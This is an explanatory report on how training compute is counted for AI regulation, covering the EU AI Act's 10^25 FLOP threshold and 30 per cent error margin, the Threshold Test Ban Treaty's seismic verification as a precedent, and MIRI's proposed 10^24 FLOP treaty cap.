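A company that trains a model above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP must tell the European Commission how much compute it used, to two significant figures (such as 2.3 × 10^25), but the Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent. The Act sets the threshold and leaves most of the counting rules to the Commission, which set them out in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

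Once a model crosses the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, regulators presume that it is as capable as the most advanced models. Its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The developer can contest the presumption, but it must supply the evidence and meet these duties until the Commission agrees. The Commission can also impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A miscount therefore does less harm than it would under a cap, where compute would be the only test.

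### A margin of 30 per cent either way

Developers may use any method of counting if, in their best judgement, the result is "accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". They must document the method, the assumptions and the uncertainties. The reported figure can be too low by up to a factor of 1.3 (0.11 orders of magnitude) or too high by up to a factor of 1.43 (0.15 orders of magnitude). Two counts of the same run could therefore differ by a factor of 1.86 and both comply. The average gap between the two methods in Erben and colleagues' 23-model comparison, a factor of 1.4, is well below that limit.

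The European Commission does not say how sure a developer must be that the error is below 30 per cent, and it does not distinguish random error from bias. A developer could count 6 FLOP per parameter per token for every model and usually stay within the margin, even though every count would be too low because this rule omits attention.

Suppose a developer calculates that a planned run will use 9 × 10^24 FLOP. With a 30 per cent margin of error, the run could use anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP. If errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale and 90 per cent are smaller than a factor of 1.3, there is about a one in four chance that the run will exceed 10^25 FLOP.

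Under the guidelines, developers must estimate the compute before the main pre-training run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate meets the threshold. If it does not, they must monitor their compute closely during training and for as long as they develop the model. On a literal reading, the central estimate decides, so this developer need not notify anyone yet. But the Commission adds that a developer may have to notify it before training ends if the run is "reasonably likely" to reach the threshold, and it does not say whether a one in four chance is enough. Erben and colleagues had asked for more clarity about how certain a developer must be in their study for the Commission's research centre. The Commission's instructions on notification and counting contain no rule for an error margin that straddles the threshold.

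A stricter regulator could have required notification whenever the upper end of the margin passed 10^25, so developers would have to notify once their estimate reached 7.7 × 10^24. Under the current rule, a developer who estimates 9.9 × 10^24 in good faith may have used as much as 1.29 × 10^25.

The margin makes most sense before training, when the developer has only a plan. The Commission gives this case as an example of why developers need the margin. The margin stays at 30 per cent after the run, although a developer with complete logs can count the compute used to train a dense model to within about 10 per cent.

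### The short formula and its condition

The Commission accepts both hardware-based and architecture-based counts, and it counts operations in every number format equally. Its general formula for architecture-based counts multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. It also gives a shorter rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token for "some dense large language models". The shorter rule uses the total number of parameters, so a sparse model such as DeepSeek-V3 needs the general formula. The annex has no worked example of the general formula.

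A footnote on the short rule appears to contain a mistake. It classes a model as large, and attention as negligible, if the model has significantly more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in a passage. Even for passages of 131,072 tokens, that is only about 11,000 parameters, far fewer than any modern language model has. The Commission probably meant the model's width, not its parameter count, because attention in a standard design adds a share equal to the passage length divided by twelve times the width.

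Because of this slip, a developer who trained a model like Llama 3.1 405B mostly on its longest passages would meet the footnote's condition and still undercount by far more than the margin allows. In a standard design, the undercount from attention alone exceeds 30 per cent once passages are longer than 3.6 times the model's width. The footnote does not excuse the error, because the developer would still have to judge the result accurate to within 30 per cent, but it could easily mislead someone who relied on it.

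### What goes into the total

For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, later training and generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find those 10.

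The Commission leaves several activities out of the total even though they may help the final model. It excludes training a teacher model, whose outputs another model learns to imitate in distillation, and training a reward model, which scores a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. It also excludes tests of the model, recomputed intermediate results, and research that improves the model only through what people learn from it, such as failed experiments.

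Erben and colleagues propose a narrower default than the Commission's. They would count all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model, with specific exclusions based on clear criteria. They point out that newer methods such as self-play, in which a model learns from its own games or attempts, use much of their compute to run the model. A developer could leave out much of that compute by reading "directly" narrowly. The Commission's broader wording makes this harder.

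The Commission also differs from Erben and colleagues on merged models. When a developer combines the parameters of existing models, the Commission counts the compute that trained all the combined parameters. This would apparently close the loophole that Erben and colleagues leave for models joined as the experts of a sparse model.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, go much further than either. They would count everything a developer spends on developing a model, whether or not the final model strictly needed it. They worry that under a narrow standard developers could move work into the exempt categories, and they criticise the Frontier Model Forum's recommendations for creating such loopholes. The table compares the three standards.

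| Compute spent on | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counted | No rule | Counted |
| Training a teacher model | Not counted | No rule | Counted, unless someone else had released it openly |
| Training a reward model | Not counted | No rule | Counted |
| Recomputing results to save memory | Not counted | Not counted | Counted |
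| Abandoned versions of the model | Not counted | Not counted | Counted |
| Testing the model | Not counted | No rule | Counted, unless the tests serve only to reduce risks to society |

The Forum also allows approximations, such as ignoring embeddings, that together change the total by less than 5 per cent. This limits what developers may knowingly leave out, whereas the Commission's 30 per cent covers errors of every kind, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Casper and colleagues also accept reasonable estimates but leave regulators to set the tolerance. They would require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with a justification for every estimate and exemption.

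Their example of a loophole is DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than 6 million dollars, which left out the training of the R1 model that served as V3's teacher. The omission may be modest in FLOP. If the teacher was the R1 that DeepSeek later released, it shares V3's pre-training, so counting it would add only its later training, which the estimate used earlier puts at about 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of V3's own total.

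### When scope alone decides

Differences in scope can be much larger. Take an invented model with 150 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. The simple rule gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Of the tokens, 1 trillion are synthetic, and the developer selected them from 5 trillion that its private teacher, with 300 billion active parameters, had generated. Generating text takes only the forward pass, or 2 FLOP per parameter per token:

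2 × (3 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^24 FLOP

Under the Commission's rule the total is 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold and a third higher than the simple count of 9 × 10^24. If only the samples the developer kept were counted, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24, just below the threshold. A developer who reported the simple count would also be outside the 30 per cent margin, which ends at 1.17 × 10^25.

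Casper and colleagues' rule would raise the total much further. If the developer trained the teacher on 15 trillion tokens, the teacher's training adds 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and full recomputation during the student's training adds another 3 × 10^24. The total is then 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 4.7 times the simple count. The gap is 0.67 orders of magnitude even without measurement error.

Excluding teachers' training compute would be less dangerous under a cap than this example suggests. A teacher that used 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP would break a cap of 10^25, so developers could use the exclusion only for teachers below the cap. They could still train one model near the limit and use it to teach another, though the compute for generating the private training data would count.

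The Commission doesn't count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. The developer in the example could therefore publish all 5 trillion tokens and bring the same model's count back down to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. Few companies would want to publish such data just to avoid some duties, but a cap would give them a stronger reason to do so. Casper and colleagues also exempt open resources, but suggest that regulators might still count anything the same developer released recently, for instance within six months before the model's development began.

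They acknowledge that their broad standard leaves the boundary of a project unclear in practice, because companies do not keep research for one model separate from research for the next. By Denain and Wu's figures, assigning all of a company's research to its final runs could raise its count four- to tenfold. A cap also has to count the same kinds of compute as the estimate of the danger point. If drafters estimate that point from the training runs of existing models, a cap on all development compute would be much stricter than they intended.

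It is harder to determine which compute counts in reinforcement learning. Compute for parameter updates clearly counts, and compute for training a reward model clearly does not. The model's attempts at problems resemble private synthetic data, so the general rule would count the compute used to generate them, including discarded attempts. The annex does not address the compute that the reward model uses to score those attempts. Chip utilisation varies so much in this phase that a developer using the hardware-based formula would have to measure it to meet the 30 per cent standard.

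### Later changes to a model

A model's total can also cross the threshold after release, because the Commission treats all later development by the same developer as part of the same model. A model that started at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and received 10^23 FLOP of further training every month would pass 10^25 in the sixth month. When several variants of one base model exceed a threshold, the Frontier Model Forum would instead have the developer report only the best of them in a given period, such as six months.

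According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This threshold is a ratio, so it combines the errors in two counts. If each count may be off by 30 per cent, a modification measured at 20 per cent of the original could really be 37 per cent. A modification measured below about 18 per cent would stay under the threshold even in the worst case. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, also had a separate threshold for developers who built further on a covered model, as Casper and colleagues note.

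### Model H

The Commission also uses training compute to decide which models are general-purpose at all. Its guideline figure is 10^23 FLOP, for models that can generate language or can turn text into images or video. To justify it, the annex estimates the compute of eight unnamed models, six from their parameters and tokens and two from chip-hours. The highest estimate is for Model H, a language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The Commission assumed a utilisation of 50 per cent:

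370,000 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The annex's estimate of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP assumes 50 per cent utilisation, so it is accurate to within 30 per cent only if the true utilisation is between about 35 and 65 per cent. Llama 3.1 405B falls in that range, but the average Nvidia job in Pedersen and colleagues' sample, at 25 per cent, does not. A developer who picked 50 per cent from a typical range, as the Commission did here, could not be confident of meeting the Commission's 30 per cent standard.

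Calculating compute from parameters and training tokens suggests that the Commission's estimate for Model H, 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, is too high. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, it would mean 108 trillion training tokens, while the other six language models in the annex trained on between 3.3 trillion and 36 trillion. With 36 trillion tokens, Model H would have used 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the Commission's figure. With 10 trillion, the number for the annex's Model G, it would have used 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about one-eleventh of the Commission's figure, which implies a utilisation of under 5 per cent. That is also below the 10^23 guideline, so whether the model counted as general-purpose would depend on the method used.

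Model H's size and chips fit Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. This identification is an inference, and the calculation does not depend on it.

Low utilisation could explain the gap, and the chip-hours may also include work other than the final training run. Distillation could also account for the whole gap. If a teacher with 30 billion parameters had processed each of 10 trillion tokens during training, its forward passes would have added 6 × 10^23 FLOP, bringing the total to 6.6 × 10^23, which matches the hardware-based count at 50 per cent utilisation. The Commission excludes the compute that trained a teacher, but the annex has no explicit rule for running one during distillation. Its general rule for the 10^25 threshold suggests that this compute counts. The 10^23 guideline uses a narrower definition, compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so it is less clear whether the teacher's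 forward passes count towards it.

The 10^23 guideline would be reasonable even without Model H, because the other seven estimates run from 7.5 × 10^22 to 3.7 × 10^23. But the annex gives developers a worked example in which the hardware-based formula may be wrong by a large factor, and the annex doesn't check the result against the number of tokens.

### Combining two counts

Erben and colleagues list agreement between the two methods as one way to verify a declared figure. When the methods disagree, a regulator could average the two counts, and the type of average matters if the gap is wide. For Model H with 10 trillion tokens, the arithmetic mean is 3.6 × 10^23, the geometric mean is 2.0 × 10^23, and the harmonic mean (twice the product of the counts divided by their sum) is 1.1 × 10^23.

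The harmonic mean is always the lowest of the three because it gives more weight to the smaller count. That makes sense if the larger count is usually wrong, for example because the chip-hours include idle time or other work. Under a cap, however, an undercount is the more dangerous error, so the harmonic mean errs in the wrong direction. For two counts that differ by a factor of 1.4, the harmonic and geometric means are less than 2 per cent apart, so the choice hardly matters in ordinary cases. In a case like Model H, at least one count must be badly wrong, and an average would hide the problem. The regulator would do better to ask for the token count and the measured utilisation.

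### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect a week earlier postponed other parts of the Act but left the duties for general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

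Some of the requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation of models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Neither account mentions a request for a compute figure or a dispute over one. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, writes that the AI Office expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk, which for most companies means estimating training compute. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office has so far worked mainly through technical discussions with companies and plans to use its formal powers when these are not enough. The Office and a company could therefore resolve a disagreement over a compute count without the public hearing of it.

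The AI Office could check a count in some detail, because developers must keep technical documentation on their models' architecture, computing resources and energy consumption and hand it over on request. The Office could then compare the two methods without having to guess at the inputs, which outsiders must do for GPT-4 and Grok 4. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply.

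## The Threshold Test Ban Treaty: a limit policed with a factor-of-two error

The closest precedent for a public dispute over a measured legal limit comes from nuclear arms control. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground at yields (explosive energy) above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Each government had to estimate the other's yields from seismic waves recorded far away, and US officials put the error in these estimates at a factor of two.

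Measurement had little to do with the choice of limit. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) write in *The Politics of Verification* that the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. According to a Russian account, *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), negotiators had already printed the treaty with a blank for the number. The limit took effect only in 1976, so both sides had almost two years to test larger warheads first, which made a slightly misjudged test seem less important at the time.

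### From a seismic wave to a yield

An underground explosion shakes the rock around it, and seismic stations thousands of kilometres away record the waves. The method is set out in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress. Analysts first measured the P wave, a pressure wave that travels through the body of the Earth and arrives before the others. They converted it to a magnitude:

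m = log(A/T) + C

A is the height of the largest swing in the first few seconds, in nanometres of ground movement. T is the duration of that swing in seconds, and C corrects for distance. A second formula relates the magnitude to the yield Y in kilotons:

m = a + b log Y + bias correction

Seismologists fitted a and b to explosions of known yield, which were American tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. The US government kept its values secret. The Office of Technology Assessment does print a formula for another wave, called Lg, which travels through the Earth's crust:

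m = 3.943 + 1.124 log Y − 0.0829 (log Y)²

This gives a magnitude of 6.00 for 150 kilotons and 6.22 for 300. Because doubling the yield raises the magnitude by only 0.22, an error of 0.1 in the magnitude becomes an error of about 37 per cent in the yield. Compute formulas do not amplify errors like this. P-wave magnitudes from single stations typically scattered by 0.3 to 0.4. Analysts reduced the scatter to 0.1 to 0.15 by correcting for the rock under each station, and reduced it further by averaging many stations.

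Yield itself was also not precisely defined. A kiloton is 10^12 calories, but only energy released promptly counts towards the yield, and "promptly" had no generally accepted definition. Neutrons from the device also release energy when they react with the surrounding ground. The two countries may therefore have calculated slightly different yields for identical explosions, just as two regulators can disagree over which operations to count in a training total.

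### What "a factor of two" meant

Seismologists use "a factor of two" to mean that the true yield lies between half and twice the estimate in 95 cases out of 100. For a reading of 150 kilotons, that range is 75 to 300. At 50 per cent confidence, the same measurements give a range of 118 to 191, so a factor of error is hard to interpret without its confidence level. US officials had also quoted a factor of two in 1974, but at 90 per cent confidence. The Office of Technology Assessment equates that with a factor of about 2.5 at 95 per cent, although a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale gives 2.3. The later factor of two therefore reflects an improved method.

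In early 1987 the Defense Department told two Senate committees that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might, with 95 per cent probability, have been as large as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment calls this misleading. If the errors are random, a 300-kiloton explosion has only about a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 or less. The chance that two such explosions would both be measured that low is 1 in 1,600, and for three it is 1 in 64,000. A government planning a series of illegal tests can't know whether each one will be overestimated or underestimated, and every extra test makes detection more likely.

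That calculation somewhat overstates the monitors' ability to catch violations, because nobody would allege one over a reading of 151 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment compares the problem to a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, at which the police ignore a radar reading of 58.7 but write a ticket above 65. By that standard, monitors would need a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons to conclude that a violation was likely. With a cut-off at 190 and the same factor-of-two error, a 300-kiloton test would read below the cut-off about one time in ten, and a 200-kiloton test 44 per cent of the time. The method was therefore good at exposing large or repeated violations but could easily miss a single small one.

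These odds assume that the error is random. If the formula had understated every Soviet test by half, three explosions of 300 kilotons would each have been estimated at about 150, and more tests would not have exposed the error. The factor of two covered both random error and bias, because nobody had calibrated the Soviet site and seismologists had widened the range for random error to allow for possible bias.

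### Why Nevada's rock made Soviet tests look bigger

The rock deep beneath the Nevada test site is unusually hot, perhaps even partly molten, and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the wave well. An explosion of the same size therefore produced a larger signal there, and a formula fitted to Nevada tests overestimated its yield. The US had already seen this problem in 1965, when it exploded an 80-kiloton device called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island. The Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the announced yield.

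The direction of the bias was clear, but its size was hard to settle without a Soviet explosion of known yield. Seismologists estimated it using surface waves and Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's outer layers and largely avoid the hot rock below. For explosions with equally strong surface waves, the P-wave magnitude was 0.3 to 0.4 lower in Nevada than at the Soviet site. If P-wave magnitudes rise with yield at about the rate in the Lg formula, an uncorrected difference of 0.35 makes every Soviet yield look about three times too large.

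The size of the correction therefore decided whether the Soviet Union appeared to comply. *Nuclear test detection*, an article from the Geophysical Institute in Alaska, reports that those who accused the Soviet Union of cheating put its largest tests at 260 to 800 kilotons. The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes put the seven largest explosions of 1976 to 1982 at close to 150 kilotons each. Sykes and colleagues later applied a correction of 0.35 to the six largest tests in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986, and the estimates averaged 150 kilotons, with a maximum of 161. With a correction of 0.25, the average would have been about 205. Sykes (1987), *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons*, concludes that US estimates had generally been too high.

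Panels of seismologists advising the US government repeatedly recommended a larger correction, and the government raised it several times. Critics of the treaty thought this looked like a search for excuses. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, the new formula halved the yield estimates, and within a year the Soviet Union had nearly doubled its yields and again appeared to be in violation.

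That sequence could also be innocent, since a government that had kept its tests small to avoid false accusations could now test up to the real limit. An overestimate is usually the safer error for a monitor, but it lowers the effective limit for anyone who complies. Inspectors who always assumed the highest plausible utilisation would likewise lower the effective compute cap for honest developers.

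### The charge of "likely violation"

In March 1987 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests "constitute a likely violation" of the treaty's obligations. The seismic case was that some Soviet tests had much larger magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons, and that the largest Soviet tests had grown markedly from about 1978. The first point depends on the bias correction. The second assumes that the Soviet Union had been testing at the full 150 kilotons before then, although it may have moved its large tests to Kazakhstan from its Arctic site.

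About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. Analysts who applied the same method to American tests put about as many above the limit. Some such readings are inevitable when countries test up to a limit. The Office of Technology Assessment calculates that if the Soviet Union had tested 20 devices at exactly 150 kilotons, there would have been a 92 per cent chance of at least one reading of 225 kilotons or more. Statistical studies of the whole series, including one by the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, found a pattern consistent with compliance. A regulator who reads many developers' compute counts one by one would face the same problem, since the largest overestimate would look like a violation.

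The accuracy that officials demanded also changed during the dispute. In 1974 they accepted a factor of two. By the late 1980s the administration was promoting an on-site method accurate to a factor of 1.3, and 1.3 became the new standard. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that many people believed officials chose 1.3 because the new method could reach it.

Van der Vink and Paine go further and argue that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay further limits on testing. Neither was neutral. Van der Vink had directed the 1988 congressional study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which was running its own seismic stations near the Soviet site. Even so, the shifting standard of accuracy is a warning for drafters of a compute cap, who could write the required accuracy and its confidence level into the treaty before any dispute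 arises.

### Calibration at the test site

The administration's preferred method was CORRTEX, which measures the shock wave while it is still crushing rock close to the bomb. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the device and lower an electrical cable into it. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom upwards. Equipment on the surface sends pulses down the cable and times their return, which shows how much of it is left from moment to moment. A larger explosion drives the shock wave outwards faster. The formula that the Los Alamos laboratory used for the radius in metres is

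R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t / W^(1/3))^0.475

where W is the yield in kilotons and t the time in milliseconds. After one millisecond the radius is 15 metres for 150 kilotons and 17 for 300, so the survey of the hole has to be very accurate. An error of one metre in the distance from the bomb changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

US officials estimated that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons, in types of rock they had experience with. It could be less accurate in other rock. In one small test in loose, dry sediment, its formula gave 30 to 82 per cent of the true yield. CORRTEX also required a simple arrangement of the bomb and its equipment, so the host country had to accept limits on how it set up the test.

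Seismologists could come close to the same accuracy by combining waves. In Nevada, P waves gave a factor of 1.45 at 95 per cent confidence, Lg waves 1.74 and a measure based on surface waves 2.13. Because the errors were largely independent, a weighted average of the three reduced the factor to 1.33. Without calibration, seismologists expected to reach only 1.5 to 1.6 at the Soviet site, because the bias would remain. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore suggested using CORRTEX on a few explosions to calibrate the site and relying on seismology afterwards. Each calibration would hold only for the surrounding area of similar rock.

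The governments tried this in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988* (Sykes and Ekström, 1989) gives a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet explosion of 14 September, calculated from surface and body waves using calibration curves derived beforehand.

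The experiment also helped assess the earlier accusations, because seismologists could reanalyze their old recordings with a better correction. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) reports that on-site calibration, new analytical methods and better knowledge of Soviet geology all lowered the estimated yields of past tests. The committee ruled out any major Soviet violation. It could not determine whether the Soviets had complied fully or committed a few slight violations, but it saw no clear military reason for them to commit slight ones. If developers had to preserve their training logs, better counting methods could later settle old disputes over compute in the same way.

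### The 1990 protocol and the "whoops" clause

Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed a new verification protocol in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed. Each side could inspect the site of any test above 35 kilotons. For tests above 50 kilotons, it could also measure the shock wave on site and record the explosion at seismic stations inside the other country.

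Both triggers were well below the limit. A 150-kiloton test would have to look three times smaller to avoid the on-site measurement, and a factor-of-two error could rarely produce that. To cheat by a large amount, the Soviet Union would have had to make a 300-kiloton explosion look like one of about 35. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought this might be possible in a huge underground cavity, but it would take years, cost hundreds of millions of dollars and risk discovery. The committee accepted that tests slightly above 150 kilotons would not be detected with certainty. A compute cap could also have low triggers. If outside estimates can be three times too low, inspections should start at a third of the cap or less.

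The two governments had also agreed on a tolerance. Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so a device meant to stay within the limit might exceed it. The State Department instructed the US ambassador in Moscow to confirm an understanding about such cases, and President Ford's administration sent it to the Senate with the treaty in 1976. Under the understanding, "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation, though either side could ask for consultations about them. It does not define "slight". Van der Vink and Paine report that people called it the "whoops" clause.

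This clause allows for error in the tester's prediction, which is separate from error in the monitor's measurement. A developer needs much less of this allowance, because a large training run lasts for weeks and its operators can stop it when the count nears the cap, whereas a bomb releases its energy in less than a millionth of a second. If a compute treaty includes a tolerance, the reason should be that honest counts can disagree, and the text should give the tolerance as a number.

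### Where a training run differs from an explosion

The argument that random error does not help a cheater is weaker for compute. Soviet officials could not predict whether seismic error would make their next test look larger or smaller. A developer knows its own utilisation, and if it achieves 55 per cent while inspectors assume 40, it can expect them to undercount its compute by a factor of about 1.4. Errors that look random across many companies may therefore be a predictable bias for each one. Inspectors could correct this by measuring utilisation on the developer's own system, as scientists did in 1988 when they measured an explosion at the actual test site.

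Calibration carries over quite well to training compute. Inspectors could time a training job of known size on a given cluster and use the result to convert its chip-hours to FLOP. They would need separate reference jobs for dense and sparse models and for each number format, much as the original treaty protocol required data from two explosions for every geologically distinct testing area. The results would go out of date sooner than the seismic ones, because software changes much faster than the rock under Kazakhstan. Nvidia's GB200 results for DeepSeek-V3 showed that new software can make the same chips much faster. If a treaty fixed its conversion factors once, every count would soon be biased.

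Repetition is also less useful for a compute cap. A weapons programme tests many devices, so the odds of 1 in 40 for a single test shrink quickly over a series. A developer may need only one run above the cap to produce a dangerous model, which it can then copy at little cost, so monitors could not wait for a pattern to emerge over years of runs.

The test ban negotiators could tolerate slight breaches because a designer learned little more from a 160-kiloton test than from a 150-kiloton one. The same may be true of compute, since under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, exceeding the cap by 10 per cent would lower the loss by only about 0.5 per cent. But a compute cap, unlike the 150-kiloton limit, is meant to keep runs below a point at which disaster could begin, so how much a breach matters depends on how far the cap is below that point.

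## The proposed 10^24 FLOP treaty limit: what inspectors could measure

Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty as a precedent for a numerical cap, but their draft agreement has no equivalent of that treaty's understanding about slight breaches. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with present methods. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers could proceed safely.

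### The thresholds

The draft treaty bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need permission and must accept monitoring, and below 10^22 they may train freely. By the estimates in earlier sections, DeepSeek-V3 and both of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models would be illegal to train. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter test model, at 7 × 10^23 FLOP, would need permission.

The treaty would set a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the parameters of many of them. Scher and colleagues see no way to stop people using these models but think governments can prevent large modifications.

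Before a run above 10^22 FLOP, the government concerned must give a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must each approve the run in writing. The developer may use only training methods on an approved list, and the agency can ask for saved copies of the model and order a pause.

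The proposed treaty would also require governments to move every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s into a declared facility within 120 days and to update a register of the chips every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

The agency's head can revise all these numbers immediately if delay would be a security risk, but the revision lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council initially consists of the United States and China. The agency may also test lawfully trained models to check whether the thresholds are still appropriate.

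### How the draft counts FLOP

The draft's only counting rule requires developers to count either the operations they performed or the equivalent number in FP16, whichever is higher. A four-bit (FP4) operation therefore counts as one operation. An FP32 operation would presumably count as two, though the draft has no conversion table.

The draft defines a training run broadly, as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning and large searches in which a developer trains many versions to find good settings. A large search could therefore count as a run under the draft, whereas the European Commission leaves out failed experiments. The definition does not specify whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, train a teacher model or recompute results. It also treats pre-training and later training as separate runs, but does not specify whether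 to add their totals for one model.

No article of the proposed treaty sets a tolerance, a required accuracy or a confidence level. The developer must give "an estimate of the total FLOP to be used". Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and leave much of the detail to annexes that negotiators would write later. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that there are "still some technical ambiguities in FLOP accounting" and that the thresholds need a more precise definition.

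Scher and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss-120b, one of their reference models, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, five times the proposed limit. Earlier estimates range from 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which would put the model under the limit, to 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, depending on the assumptions.

A miscount could also have much worse consequences than under the EU's AI Act. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence. Other governments may respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. The Executive Council reviews such attacks afterwards but need not approve them first, so a government could act on its own estimate of another country's training run.

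A government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council can then order an inspection, and the host must grant access within 24 hours. Five days may be enough to check a count if the developer has kept full logs and both sides already agree on the method. It would not be enough to negotiate a method, which took the nuclear powers more than a decade. The Council decides by consensus, so if the United States accused China, China would apparently have to agree that it had broken the rules.

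### Reasons for a low limit

MIRI's main reason for the limit is that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or a model that can do AI research on its own. Scaling laws do not give this number, because they predict loss instead of capability and assume that training methods and data stay the same, while both are improving quickly.

MIRI did not consider the leading models of the time dangerous in the sense relevant to the treaty, but thought they might be close. AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. MIRI recommends setting the limit below the existing frontier because a limit that is too high could let someone train a model that nobody can contain.

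Another reason is delay, since the proposal expected a treaty to take effect one or two years after it was written. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and adds that newer data suggest a faster fall. At the threefold rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP on the day the treaty took effect would match a run of 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of writing. A cap set at a third of DeepSeek-V3's compute in 2025 could therefore allow a model at least as capable as DeepSeek-V3 by the time it took effect.

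### Two years on sixteen chips

Clusters of up to 16 H100s need no monitoring, so the draft depends on such a cluster being too slow to reach 10^24 FLOP in a practical time. MIRI puts the time at 730 days, which it calls "unprecedentedly long" and possibly detectable. The arithmetic is

10^24 ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or 731 days

This is the time if the H100 runs at its full FP16 speed. Scher and colleagues get the same figure by assuming FP8 at 50 per cent utilisation, which gives the same speed. They call these assumptions "realistic but optimistic". The table shows how the time changes with the assumptions and includes a cluster of seven newer B200 chips.

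| Cluster and assumptions | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, FP16 at full speed or FP8 at 50% | 7.3 days | 73 days | 731 days (2 years) |
| 16 H100s, FP16 at 40% | 18 days | 183 days | 1,829 days (5 years) |
| 16 H100s, FP8 at full speed | 3.7 days | 37 days | 366 days (1 year) |
| 7 B200s, 85% of operations in FP4, at 40% | 6.7 days | 67 days | 666 days (1.8 years) |

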